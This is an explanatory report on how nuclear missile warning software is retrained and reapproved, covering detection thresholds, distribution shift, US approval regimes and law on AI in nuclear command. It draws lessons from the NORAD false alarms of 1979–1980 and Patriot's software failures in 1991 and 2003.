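# Retraining and Recertifying Nuclear Missile Warning Software

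## What missile warning software does and why it is hard to keep current

Missile warning systems detect launches of long-range missiles and report to a country's leaders within minutes what is in the air and where it is heading. The United States and Russia have run them since the Cold War, using infrared satellites to detect launches and large radars to track the missiles in flight. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes perhaps ten or fifteen minutes. People don't have time to go through the raw sensor data, so software analyzes it first. The detector is the part of that software that determines from sensor data whether a missile launch has happened, and of what type.

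A detector's accuracy depends on its model of the missiles it may encounter, and that model becomes outdated as other countries field new missiles and decoys. But a faulty update can itself cause a false report of an attack, so the US military tests and approves changes before crews rely on them. The challenge is to update often enough to keep up while adding as little of that danger as possible. The detectors themselves are secret, and almost all the public information about updating them is American, mostly rules, contract notices and press releases.

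### One launch, from the silo to the president

An intercontinental missile's motors burn for three to five minutes after launch, and the exhaust is bright enough in the infrared for a satellite 36,000 kilometres up to record it. *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article by Sodders from the Space Force's acquisition command, describes the two generations of US satellites that do this. The Defense Support Program began launching satellites in the 1970s, and the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) is its successor. Both send their data to the ground, where software searches it for signs of launches. The Space Force is moving that processing to a new ground system called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). The 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which receives the results, has what Sodders calls a "no-fail mission" around the clock, and FORGE should be supporting it by early 2027.

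When the missile's motors stop, its bright plume disappears and it coasts through space as a much fainter object. Ground radars pick it up some minutes later. The Upgraded Early Warning Radars, on US territory and in Europe, detect and track both intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. An operator can then compare the satellite's report with the radar's. Warning specialists call confirmation by two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology".

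The reports go to command centres, above all the complex inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado that serves NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack on North America. According to a government notice that InstantMarkets reposted as *REQUEST FOR INFORMATION RFI for FA872323R0003 Missile Warning MWMissile Tracking MTEnhancement Integration*, the system there combines launch information "from certified sources", assesses the nature of the attack and warns the leaders of both countries. Other software connects the systems in the warning chain. Newell's *PEO Digital sharpens picture for Cheyenne Mountain Complex* describes a program that links two strategic early warning systems and passes messages from the combatant commands, the top US operational headquarters, through a command-and-control system. A fault in such a link could corrupt a warning even if the detector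 had worked perfectly.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing US systems as semi-automated. They detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the information and judge the threat. The U.S. Air Force instruction *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2019) divides nuclear command into five functions. Warning fits under "situation monitoring", which includes collecting and assessing information about adversary forces. Consultation about the use of nuclear weapons belongs to a separate function, "decision making". A detector performs only situation monitoring, but its reports shape what decision makers consider and how much time they have.

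### From brightness to a launch report

The US government does not publish the algorithms in its operational detectors, but physics and open engineering practice narrow down how one must work.

The software first removes the steady background from each infrared image, leaving hot spots. Most of these are not missiles but wildfires, gas flares or sunlight glinting off clouds or water. It then links spots from one image to the next into tracks, which separate rockets that climb and accelerate from fires that stay in place. For each moving track, the software plots brightness over time. The curve rises at ignition, often dips when one stage burns out and the next takes over, and falls at the end of powered flight. One satellite gives only a line of sight, but the lines from two satellites cross at the rocket's location, and whether that point is over a known silo field or a space-launch site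 helps identify the rocket. Together, these measurements make up the missile's signature, the pattern a detector uses to recognise its type. A radar return can also serve as a signature. The software then reports the launch's time, place, heading and probable type.

In a detector with hand-set rules, engineers write the tests themselves (so much acceleration, so long a burn) and store a template for each known missile. To match a track, the software can compute for each type $k$

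$$D_k = \sum_t \frac{(b(t) - m_k(t))^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $b(t)$ is the observed brightness at time $t$, $m_k(t)$ is the brightness that the template predicts and $\sigma$ is the usual size of the measurement noise. The type with the smallest $D_k$ wins, provided the fit is close enough. If every fit is poor, the software can report a launch of unknown type.

A learned detector gets its decision rule from training data. Engineers show it many labelled tracks, and a training procedure adjusts thousands or millions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs agree with the labels. The detector can use combinations of features that no engineer would have thought to write down. Machine learning has already come close to this part of the chain. Agahi cites software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude.

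The two designs go out of date in much the same way, but engineers update them differently. To add a missile to a template library, an engineer adds an entry that can be read and checked, though the new template may capture tracks that used to match a similar one. Retraining a learned detector on a new missile generally changes weights that the detector also uses to recognise the old ones. Engineers can't tell from the new weights whether the detector still recognises everything it did before, so they have to test all of it again.

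### The threshold

Most detectors compute a score and report a launch when the score exceeds a threshold. They can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report of an attack or launch that did not happen. A missed detection is a real launch that the detector fails to report or assigns to the wrong class, such as when it labels an incoming warhead carrier as a satellite launcher.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. In an invented example, harmless hot spots score around 0 and familiar missiles around 6, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

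| Threshold | False alarms per 100,000 harmless events | Missed detections per 1,000 launches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 23 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 159 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 nearly eliminates false alarms but makes the detector miss about one launch in six. Lowering it back to 3 catches more launches but brings back the false alarms. The problem is worse because real launches are much rarer than harmless events. If 100,000 harmless events and 100 real launches occur in the same period, more than half of all reports at a threshold of 3 are false, even though the detector handles well over 99 per cent of harmless events correctly.

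Nuclear warning needs both columns close to zero, and no threshold can achieve that. It requires a wider gap between the two groups, which means better sensors, a better detector or a second, independent source of evidence. Because human crews can query a doubtful report, designers can set a lower threshold at the first stage than they could if the software's output went straight to the president.

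### Why a good detector goes stale

Those figures hold only if future missiles score like past ones. A difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it now receives is called distribution shift, and a detector is stale when its training data no longer represent the missiles it may face. Suppose a new missile in the example has a dimmer plume and scores around 5 instead of 6. At a threshold of 4, the detector missed 23 of every 1,000 familiar launches, but it would miss 159 of every 1,000 new ones without any fault in the software. Lowering the threshold to 3 would restore the old miss rate but raise the number of false alarms from 3 to 135.

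Real missiles have changed in several ways. Russia and China are developing hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Sodders notes that they appear dimmer on radar and that some glide and manoeuvre. The launch of a gliding weapon may look ordinary, but the weapon is harder to predict once it leaves the arc that a coasting warhead would follow. North Korea's missiles have changed in the launch phase. Its earlier intercontinental missiles burned liquid fuel, but the Hwasong-18, first flown in April 2023, burns solid fuel. Solid propellant usually contains aluminium, whose hot oxide particles brighten the plume, and solid stages tend to burn out sooner, so both the height and the length of the brightness curve change. In an older case, Britain brought an upgrade called Chevaline into service in 1982 for its Polaris submarine missiles, replacing three warheads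 with two warheads and a load of decoys. An infrared satellite would have recorded much the same launch as before, but a radar would have detected many objects for which it had no examples.

Examples of a new missile in flight are scarce because nearly all come from test flights. North Korea flew the Hwasong-18 three times in 2023, on steep, lofted paths into the sea rather than the flatter path of an attack. No country has ever carried out a nuclear missile attack, so there are no recordings of the event that matters most. Conventional wars provide many examples of real launches, but of shorter-range missiles.

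Three flights of a new missile prove little about how reliably a detector will catch it. If the flights count as independent trials, even a detector that misses 63 per cent of launches would catch all three about one time in twenty, because $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 2 per cent takes 149 flights without a miss. Engineers can also simulate the missile's plume from what intelligence agencies know of its motors, and use data from similar types, but a detector trained on simulations will inherit any errors in them.

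New sensors also change the data. FORGE has to process data from two more families of warning satellites as they reach orbit, and each new instrument will record the same missile somewhat differently. Lt. Col. Dan Groller, who leads the FORGE programme, told Sodders that "by design we should never be done."

Configuration control keeps a team from updating a learned detector with every new test flight within the week, even though that is technically possible. Under this rule, no part of the certified baseline, the exact version of software and data approved for use, can change without a recorded request, review and approval. The Air Force's 2019 instruction sets up a configuration management process of this kind for nuclear communications equipment. For a learned detector, the rule has to cover the weights, since changing them can alter behaviour as much as new code would, and it makes sense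 to cover the training data as well.

Without this rule, nobody could say which version had passed which test. But the rule also lengthens both the release interval, which is the time between releases, and the update lag, which is the time from freezing the training data to using the resulting detector. A team that releases every month can still have a lag of a year if each version spends eleven months in testing and approval. The lag determines how old the detector's information about the threat is on the day it enters service.

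### Four different approvals

At least four separate approvals apply to warning software, and a release can have one and lack another. Officials and journalists often describe military software as "certified" or "approved", as if there were only one approval.

The Air Force grants nuclear safety design certification when software that can affect a nuclear weapon meets nuclear safety criteria. Its instruction on nuclear certification applies to software, equipment and people in operations with nuclear weapons or nuclear weapon systems. A launch detector gives people information but does not arm weapons. The 2019 instruction on nuclear communications also leaves early warning radars out of its definition of the Air Force's nuclear communications weapon system. A detector therefore probably falls outside this certification, but neither document settles the question, and a direct connection to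 weapon equipment could change the answer.

A source such as a radar or satellite must be certified for the warning mission before its reports can enter the national warning picture. The Cheyenne Mountain system therefore correlates data only from the "certified sources" mentioned in the notice on InstantMarkets.

Operational acceptance is the Space Force's decision that a new or modified system may be used for its real mission. Its scope can be quite narrow. FORGE's software framework was first accepted at a centre at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado that provides battlespace awareness and technical intelligence. That acceptance did not cover the strategic warning mission of the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, and Sodders lists FORGE's move into that mission as a later step.

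An authorization to operate is an official's formal acceptance of a system's cybersecurity risk. It does not assess whether the detector can tell one missile from another. Section 1521 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 sets timelines for these authorizations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The 2027 bill would standardise the underlying Risk Management Framework across the services to "accelerate secure software delivery", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. But a quicker authorization will not bring a retrained detector to the crew much sooner if acceptance testing takes longer than the security review.

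### What US law requires of people and of AI

Current law protects human control over nuclear use in general terms but barely addresses warning software. The main text is *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the US Congress's annual defence authorization act. In the first half, Congress states its view that considered use of AI can strengthen the security of "early warning networks", but that new risks need particular care. The second half makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military executes a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

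The campaign group Encode, which helped develop the provision, reads it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while keeping human judgment over nuclear use. This reading goes slightly beyond the text, which mentions the security of warning networks but not the detection of missiles, and which protects human action that comes after the president has decided. The provision does not limit how far a learned detector may shape the warning the president relies on to decide. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a policy statement rather than a statute, also covered the steps before the decision, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

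President Trump signed the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on 18 December 2025. *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the Federation of American Scientists' overview of the act's nuclear provisions, covers missiles, bombers and new warheads but lists nothing on AI in nuclear command.

The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 bill would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The prohibition would still allow a learned detector to report a launch, because a report is not a decision to fire.

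Other parts of the draft are more relevant to warning software. The Pentagon's testing office would have to ensure that covered systems work "against adaptive adversaries", which in effect requires testing for distribution shift. That office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The bill on which the committee largely based its text also requires one review before development and another before fielding, according to the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026). If a warning detector counted as a covered AI capability, and each retrained version counted as a new fielding, the fielding review would become a fifth approval.

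None of this is law yet. The House passed its own version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. A motion to take up the Senate bill was withdrawn on 23 July, the last action BillTrack50 lists for it. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to write such limits into the act. The Pentagon's standing rule, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but a warning detector is not a weapon. The Arms Control Association also points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

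### Russia, China and other countries

Outsiders can count Russia's warning radars and follow its satellites, and China also has early warning satellites and large radars. Very little is public about the software behind them. Outsiders don't know how the detectors work, how often engineers update them or who approves a new version. Soviet warning software is best known for a failure in September 1983, when a recently introduced satellite system reported American missile launches after sunlight reflected off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. The physics of missile plumes and the scarcity of test flights are the same for every country, so Russian and Chinese detectors must age as American ones do. It is unknown whether either country requires anything like the American approvals when engineers update them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed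 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their shared statement did not mention warning software.

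## False alarms from testing and faults at the North American warning centre, 1979–1980

Between November 1979 and June 1980, NORAD's computers in Cheyenne Mountain repeatedly sent American command posts false reports of Soviet missile attacks. The incidents are unusually well documented because Congress investigated them at the time and the government later declassified many of the internal memos. In most cases, the satellites and radars worked correctly and reported no attack. The false data entered the warning system downstream of these sensors, through a broken part or during tests.

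### From the sensors to the command posts

The computers belonged to a system called 427M. It had 84 machines and more than ten million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the 1980 alarms, traced how warnings moved through the system.

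Four command posts received missile warnings: NORAD; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. The infrared satellites and the PAVE PAWS radar, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data straight to all four. Other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. A duty officer at SAC therefore received information about a submarine-missile attack from two sources, the sensors themselves and NORAD's computers.

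When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, officers at the command posts conferred. A "missile display conference" involved the duty officers, a "threat assessment conference" added senior commanders, and a "missile attack conference" would have added the president. In 1979 the duty officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four incidents in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

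Of those four incidents, only the ones on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980 began without a real missile or rocket. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false launch report. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the range of possible impact points for one of them appeared to include the United States.

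### Simulated missiles on a live display

The fullest contemporary account of the November alarm is in the memos by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter that a test attack scenario had accidentally entered NORAD's live warning display. As designed, the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's crew could not tell at first that the attack was fake, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference.

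Doubts arose within a minute. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon had data directly from the sensors, and it did not match NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The radars and satellites were working normally, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites showed no launches. Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the arrival of the test data to NORAD's assessment.

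NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency airborne command post took off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president or Brown aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. A much later Air Force article, Smith's *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, says that commanders notified the president and prepared nuclear forces to respond. The documents from 1979 contradict both claims.

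### The tape story

Based on Pentagon briefings, newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had mistakenly loaded a training tape into the live computer. Many later accounts repeat this, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The National Security Archive calls the story a distortion. It says NORAD was testing the 427M computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation appeared on the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain.

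NORAD's investigators tried for four months to reproduce the failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder, but still could not when they ran their last test on 14 February 1980. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

The accounts differ less than they seem to. The scenario may well have been on a tape, since a State Department cable to the US mission at NATO described the mistaken transmission of part of a test tape. Nobody established whether a person made the wrong connection or the computers let the data through. Smith says a test of new software was meant for an offline backup but the testers ran it on the operational system, which would be a human error. Hartinger's letter is better evidence because he had the results of the investigation, and he was less sure of the cause.

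The remedy depends on the cause. Better training and labelling might stop a technician from loading the wrong tape. If test data can reach the live display by an unknown route, it is safest to test on a separate machine. NORAD had already asked for one, but its officers told Senator Hart in December 1979 that the request had failed for "lack of funds". Brown's first remedy was cheaper. He told Carter that nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning.

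### Two more test errors in March 1980

Test data reached the warning network again on 5 and 6 March 1980. Memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describe both cases.

On 5 March, with a NORAD general present, engineers were using tapes of simulated targets to verify PAVE PAWS West, a new radar site not yet in service. After two successful simulations, the engineers started another tape at 19:44 Greenwich time, and the radar's computer misidentified one simulated target as real. The report went to NORAD, which convened a missile display conference a minute later. Officers immediately recognised the error, and no forces reacted. The contractor had to correct the software.

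This test succeeded in one respect, because it exposed a software fault before anybody relied on the radar. But the site had a working connection to NORAD even though it had not been approved. Running a candidate detector in parallel with the certified one carries the same risk unless engineers keep its output away from the crews.

The next day NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon were testing 427M with a satellite ground station in Australia. The organisers had notified everyone 72 hours ahead, switched on override lights at NORAD and opened a voice link between the participants. Then an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. According to a second memo, from the Pentagon's research chief, the mistake stemmed from a wrong order given by an operator at Buckley in Colorado. The participants recognised the problem at once because they knew that a test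 was under way, whereas in November the crews had had to work out for themselves that the attack was a simulation. NORAD still held a display conference, but again no forces reacted.

### A chip that turned zeros into twos

The next alarms came from equipment in everyday use. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that false missile counts appeared for six seconds on 28 May 1980 and that officers dismissed them at once. The fault returned six days later and lasted about half an hour.

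According to Hart and Goldwater's reconstruction, at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more missiles. SAC called NORAD, whose crew had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller ordered the alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines so they could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. Then SAC's display showed intercontinental missiles, and after another interval the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched missiles.

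Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected anything, the posts were receiving different numbers, and the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack. According to a NORAD talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), counts such as 200 and 2,000 appeared suddenly.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone understood there was no attack. But such a conference automatically required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff. The aircraft took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours.

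Investigators traced the fault to a communications multiplexer, which put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent messages to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. A failing 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200.

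The fault may also explain a famous story about November 1979. In his memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes, Robert Gates wrote that an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. The hour fits the June alarm. The figure 2,200 also fits, because it contains only twos and zeros, but 250 does not fit. Gates blamed exercise tapes, so he or Brzezinski may have merged two events.

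To find the fault, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, with the lines to the other command posts still live. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June the error recurred, and SAC crews started their engines again. A program change that NORAD had installed after 3 June to recognise a repeat did not immediately catch it. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference, and the president's airborne command post, which had taxied into position on 3 June, did not move. NORAD then switched to a backup computer and kept it in use while engineers verified the repairs. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

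### How dangerous were the alarms?

Brown found the November alarm reassuring because people had overridden the computers before the error could spread. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war either. But they noted "an air of confusion" after officers had recognised the June data as false, and they asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack during it.

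The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, is more critical, arguing that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes when the command system itself had design problems. He adds that the same alarms could have gone worse during a crisis or Soviet missile tests. The record supports him on the design. A chip failure turned into a missile count only because NORAD used attack messages to test its lines and could not see what it was sending out.

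### The repairs and their cost

NORAD removed the missile counts from its line-check messages. Its engineers wrote programs to verify that each outgoing message matched the data used to create it, and installed a display of what the other command posts were receiving. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the bombers at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

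NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, a standard way to detect corrupted messages. The sender treats the message as a polynomial $M(x)$ whose coefficients are its bits, and computes

$$R(x) = x^r M(x) \bmod G(x)$$

where $G(x)$ is a fixed polynomial of degree $r$ that both ends know. The sender attaches the remainder $R(x)$, and the receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. With $r = 16$, a randomly garbled message gets through only about once in 65,000 times. But the check covers only errors that occur after the sender has computed $R(x)$. If the chip had changed a zero to a two before that step, the receiver would have accepted the false number as correct. The programs that compared output with input covered that gap.

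The largest item was the Off-Site Test Facility in Colorado Springs, the separate computer that NORAD had failed to get before the alarms. Engineers there could develop and stress-test software on a functional copy of 427M that had no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. The facility began limited operation on 29 September 1980 and cost $16 million, according to GAO. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months. The Air Force also set up a test control unit in 1980 to keep test data away from live systems. Smith reports that the unit oversees about 150 test and exercise configurations a year and has never had an incident, though this is the unit's own account.

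### An upgrade that was late and incomplete

The individual errors occurred in a system that had gone into service before it was ready. The Air Force began the 427M upgrade in 1968 to replace computers that had been running only since 1966. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs required NORAD to use the standard computers of the military's worldwide command network. Those computers had not been designed for data that needed an immediate response, and NORAD's programmers spent nearly $3 million a year making the standard software work in real time. NORAD had to postpone 49 missile warning requirements because it lacked computer capacity. Dividing the work among eight contractors under four contract offices made matters worse.

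In 1981 GAO compared the 427M upgrade's schedule of 155 months with the 64 months NORAD gave for a typical upgrade. Buying the computers took the usual 34 months, so nearly all of the delay came in building, converting and testing the system.

The old system kept improving while its replacement, 427M, was being developed. According to *Cheyenne Mountain System Acquisitions* (Conoley, 1990), a study by an officer who had worked on the successor programmes, 427M could by 1977 match the old system only as it had been in 1974. A review group then recommended declaring 427M operational once it matched the old system, even though it fell far short of its specification. The Air Force did so in September 1979, two months before the first false alarm. GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981) says the Air Force had "accepted the deficient system".

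GAO blamed the false alarms on faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages, not on the unsuitable computers. It blamed the computers and fragmented management for the delays. It also rejected Hart and Goldwater's proposal for a blanket exemption from the normal rules for buying computers, because it found no evidence that those rules had caused either problem.

In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, told Congress that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the 1979 and 1980 alarms but that false events "have not stopped". He also reported that 427M's functions were so entangled that changing its software was very difficult. NORAD and the other command posts processed data differently, so they could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980, but about half of the differences remained.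 The Pentagon had promised a replacement for 427M for 1987, but it would now come in 1992 at the earliest.

By July 1989 the Air Force had been working on five replacement programmes for almost eight years, and no phase of any of them was operational. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found a pattern of deferring problems instead of solving them. GAO's second *Attack Warning* report, published that September, counted 29 unresolved critical deficiencies. The Air Force had accepted new communications hardware that failed to meet 12 specifications, and did not plan to test it formally until July 1990. GAO recommended that the Pentagon's acquisition board justify any decision to continue before the Air Force had a sound plan for fixing the deficiencies. The board let the programme go ahead that October, and GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented".

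The delays also slowed updates to the system in service. According to Conoley, the Air Force agreed to limit new versions of 427M to one a year, except in emergencies, to give the developers of one replacement programme a stable target.

### What stricter recertification would have prevented

Retesting and reapproving the whole system after every change would not alone have prevented NORAD's June 1980 alarms, because they came from a part that failed in service. The software had not changed and would presumably have passed the same tests again. A tougher original certification might have helped if testers had deliberately corrupted a message inside the multiplexer and noticed that nothing stopped it from going out. Retesting would have been most useful for the program change after 3 June. Engineers could have fed the changed program false counts to see whether it caught them, which might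 have shortened the second alarm but would not have repaired the chip.

The November and March alarms happened during tests, so requiring more tests on equipment connected to the live network would have created more opportunities for the same mistake. Recertification would have helped only if the rules had also required tests to be isolated from that network. The $16 million facility provided that isolation for 427M.

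Stricter approval would most clearly have changed the decision to accept 427M in September 1979. If the Air Force had insisted on the original specification, 427M would probably have stayed offline while engineers finished it, and neither the November test data nor the faulty multiplexer's output could have reached the command posts in the same way. But NORAD would have had to rely longer on its 1960s computers, whose parts were becoming less reliable and harder to replace.

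## Patriot's late software fix in 1991 and mistaken identification in 2003

No public record describes deaths caused by an out-of-date nuclear warning detector, but similar failures in Patriot, a conventional air defence system, have led to deaths. A Patriot battery's radar tracks aircraft and short-range missiles, and its crew can shoot them down. In February 1991 a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and the software that corrected the fault arrived the next day. In March 2003 another battery shot down a British Tornado after its software classed the aircraft as a missile.

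### The clock error at Dhahran

The Army designed Patriot to move around Europe, stay in one place for a few hours and shoot at Soviet aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in fixed positions for weeks and faced Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound. The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how long running times and fast targets together caused the software to fail.

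When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed only the returns from the range gate, a window around that point. Finding the object there confirmed that it was a Scud. An error in the time moved the window away from the missile.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100… and never ends, much as one third never ends in decimal. The computer's registers held 24 bits, so it cut off the rest. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* puts the resulting error at about 0.000000095 per tick. The clock ticks 36,000 times an hour, so after $T$ hours the accumulated error in seconds is

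$$e(T) = 36{,}000\,T \times 0.1 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.00343\,T$$

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. Alpha Battery, which was guarding Dhahran's air base, had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, although the General Accounting Office elsewhere gives 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too large for Patriot to track the missile.

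The rounding error alone does not explain the failure. As Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, pointed out, tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the computer shortens both clock times in the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. He found that one of the wartime updates had added a more accurate conversion routine. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, but the programmers had not inserted it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a rough time from an accurate one. With $\varepsilon = 2^{-20}$, the elapsed time came out as

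$$t_2 - t_1(1-\varepsilon) = (t_2 - t_1) + \varepsilon t_1$$

The last term keeps growing while the system stays on. If the software had used the old routine for both times, the error for pulses less than a second apart would have been under a millionth of a second. If Skeel is right, an incomplete update made a harmless error dangerous, and Dhahran is an example of a bad software change as well as a late correction.

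The Army was changing the software quickly. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an Army history, lists six new versions during the Gulf deployment. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that draws on *Aviation Week* reporting, cites an American commander's estimate that wartime changes took two weeks instead of the usual two years. The peacetime pace was still slow two decades later. According to the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, a user test of one later Patriot version ran from May 2012 to January 2013 and ended with regression testing, which checks that changed software still does what it did before.

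More months of testing might not have exposed the clock fault. After an hour of running, the range gate had shifted by only 7 metres, so a tester who restarted the system every morning might never have noticed. To expose the fault, testers had to leave the system on for days, as the Army did in an endurance test after the war.

### Fifteen days from field data to delivery

The Army was slow to learn of the fault because Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders refused to attach portable ones for fear of causing a shutdown. The Israelis used portable recorders, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, showing the 20 per cent shift after eight hours. By then, Iraq had been firing Scuds at Dhahran for three weeks.

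The General Accounting Office and Saǧlam between them supply the dates of the correction.

| Stage | February 1991 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, programming and release | 11–16 | 5 |
| From release to leaving the United States | 16–23 | 7 |
| Flight to Riyadh | 23–24 | 1 |
| From Riyadh to Dhahran | 24–26 | 2 |

The Scud struck at 8:32 p.m. on 25 February. Army officials attributed the delay to arranging air and ground transport in wartime, but the cassettes spent only about three days in transit. The longest stage was the week between release and departure, and the public accounts do not show how much of that week was spent copying the software, waiting for an aircraft or doing anything else. If the cassettes had left on the day of release and travelled at the same speed, they would have arrived on 19 February.

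The software fix did not have the highest delivery priority, probably because the engineers did not think the fault was urgent. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on Army documents released to the Associated Press, reports that technicians considered the fix less important than other improvements they were making. They assumed that crews never left the computer on for more than several hours. None of these accounts mentions a certification or approval step that delayed the release.

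Crews could have avoided the problem without new software by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. They only needed to know how often to restart it. Army officials could have worked this out from the Israeli figures, since a shift of 20 per cent in eight hours means 50 per cent in 20 hours, but the General Accounting Office found that they had not done the calculation. On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was. According to the Associated Press story, no alert went out, but the auditors' later account is probably correct because it describes the message's contents.

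The 100 hours before the strike began on the afternoon of 21 February, so Alpha Battery must have passed the 20-hour limit by about midday on 22 February. For the next three days it was unable to track a Scud. Two more Scuds came towards Dhahran on the 23rd, according to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*, but one was on a harmless path and the other broke up in flight, so neither exposed the problem. A message telling crews to restart every eight hours would have exposed it. Restarting would also have put the battery out of action for less time than installing the update, which took at least an hour or two.

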